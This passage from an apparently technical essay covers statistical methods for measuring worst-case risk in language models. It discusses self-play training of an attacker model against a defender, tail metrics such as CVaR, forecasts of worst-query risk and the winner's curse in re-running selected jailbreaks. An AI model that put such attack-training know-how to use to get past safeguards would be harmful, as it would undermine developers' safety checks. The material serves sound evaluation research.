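where $z$ is the answer to prompt $y$, and this is affine in $Q$. Variety matters against a moving target because real training falls short of this ideal. Developers have limited time, as in the example of the two patches, and a change that improves the answer to one prompt can worsen the answer to another.

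Training an attacker against a defender that is also being trained does not guarantee diverse attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender in alternation and rewarded the attacker only for success. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between eight attacks with the same goal, over 26 goals. After 24 updates of the attacker and 12 of the defender, diversity had fallen to 61–63% of its starting value in all three runs, and the success rate against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

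These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who compared self-play with training against a fixed defender. Tava compared the trained attacker with its own starting point and did not include a fixed defender. Self-play may reduce the diversity of attacks and still preserve more of it than training against a fixed defender. Tava's defender also failed to keep up with the attacker, whose median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. Training therefore put little pressure on the attacker to find new kinds of attack.

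None of these experiments isolates the kind of hidden variation in the two-version example. A direct test would have the attacker make several attempts on one version of the model without knowing which version it is. It would then compare attacks drawn independently at random with the best fixed plan and the best adaptive plan.

### Tails over a fixed set of prompts

The worst prompt may be one that nobody would send, so some evaluators fix a distribution of prompts and measure the tail of the model's scores on it. *SHARP* (2026) scores the social harm of a model's answer to each prompt in a fixed collection, then compares models mainly by their average score on the worst 5% of prompts, which is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses weighted averages of quantiles, a wider family that includes the mean, value-at-risk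 and CVaR.

Here the evaluator has set the proportions of the prompts, so no adversary can exploit the concavity of CVaR by mixing them. If the evaluator instead reports the highest CVaR over several sources of prompts, a mixture of sources can have a higher CVaR than any single source, so finding the worst case requires the search over thresholds.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that the severity of an answer passes a threshold. Their method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe answers, generates similar prompts that are at least as severe, and repeats. If each step keeps the most severe tenth, and after three steps 40% of the prompts pass the threshold, the estimated probability is

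$$0.1^3\times0.4=0.0004.$$

The researchers applied the estimation method to excessively long or repetitive answers from ten open-weight models, and to long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some estimates took only 200 evaluations.

Eshra and colleagues' estimates varied greatly with the distribution of prompts, which they generate from the vocabulary of a separate language model. They make the tested model's answers deterministic, so each prompt either passes the threshold or does not. An adversary free to choose the distribution could therefore raise the probability to 100% by always sending a single prompt that passes. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts but, as Eshra and colleagues say, they do not show how often users will see the behaviour.

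An evaluator can also use the tail of a small sample to forecast the risk from the worst prompt in a larger one. Jones and colleagues convert the elicitation probability $p$ of each query to the score $-\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that far enough into the tail, the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Their forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 86% of their misuse tests. The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample, so it does not cover an adversary who finds a new kind of attack.

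Each run is expensive for systems that make several model calls per task, so *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) directs the evaluation budget to the steps whose uncertainty most affects the final CVaR.

### The worst observed rate is usually too high

Theory lets the evaluator ignore mixtures, but the evaluator still has to estimate which prompt is worst. Suppose 1,000 prompts each fail 1% of the time, and the evaluator samples 100 answers to each. The number of failures for one prompt has a binomial distribution, with a probability of about 0.34% of reaching 5 and 0.05% of reaching 6. These are small chances for one prompt, but there are 1,000 prompts:

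| Highest failure rate observed | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 4% or less | 3% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 6% | 35% |
| 7% or more | 7% |

In about nine cases out of ten, the highest observed failure rate would be 5% or 6%, even though all prompts have the same true failure rate. With only 10 samples per prompt, the highest observed rate would usually be 20%. With 1,000 samples per prompt, it would be just over 2%.

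Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size when a developer picks the best of $K$ candidate changes to a system, and the same formula applies to picking the worst of $K$ prompts. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the measured rates, let $h^2$ be the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and let $\kappa_K$ be the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. If all the quantities are normally distributed and the errors are independent, the selected prompt's measured rate exceeds its true rate on average by

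$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

In the example, $h^2=0$, $\sigma$ is about 1 percentage point and $\kappa_{1000}$ is about 3.24, so the formula predicts a highest rate of about 4.2%. The exact average of the highest rate is about 5.5%. The formula's prediction is too low because counts of rare failures have a long upper tail, which makes the winner's curse worse for the failures that safety evaluators study.

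The remedy, as with the 384 generated attacks in the first section, is to test the selected prompt again and report only the failure rate in the new samples. In the example, 1,000 new answers would usually contain 4 to 16 failures, showing that the prompt's true failure rate is close to 1%. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends that researchers who choose the best of several prompts for labelling texts also evaluate it on separate data, because selecting and evaluating on the same data causes bias even when nobody trains the model. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested a method that scores the chosen prompts on held-out data and found errors of less than 0.1 percentage points.

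The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues shows why attacks on language models need this check. Every attack in their selected set had succeeded at least once, so counting the original successes would give a success rate of 100%. Many of these attacks failed when the organisers ran them again on the same model. For Claude and GPT models, the success rate on the second run was at least 50%.

Fresh samples remove the bias in the selected prompt's rate, but the evaluator may have selected the wrong prompt. If $\hat p_i$ is the first measured rate of prompt $i$, $p_i$ is its true rate and $s$ is the selected prompt, then

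$$\mathbb{E}[p_s]\;\le\;\max_i p_i\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i\hat p_i\Big].$$

On average, the fresh rate therefore underestimates the worst case, and the highest first rate overestimates it. Reporting both shows how much the estimate depends on selection. If they are far apart, the evaluator can sample each of the 20 or so most dangerous prompts many more times, choose again, and compute the final figure from a new batch.

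An evaluator who finds no failures needs no correction for the number of prompts. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts failed at least 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in its 100 samples would be at most $0.97^{100}$, or about 4.8%. The chance of seeing none across all the prompts would be no higher. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that every tested prompt fails less than 3% of the time, but this bound does not apply to untested prompts.
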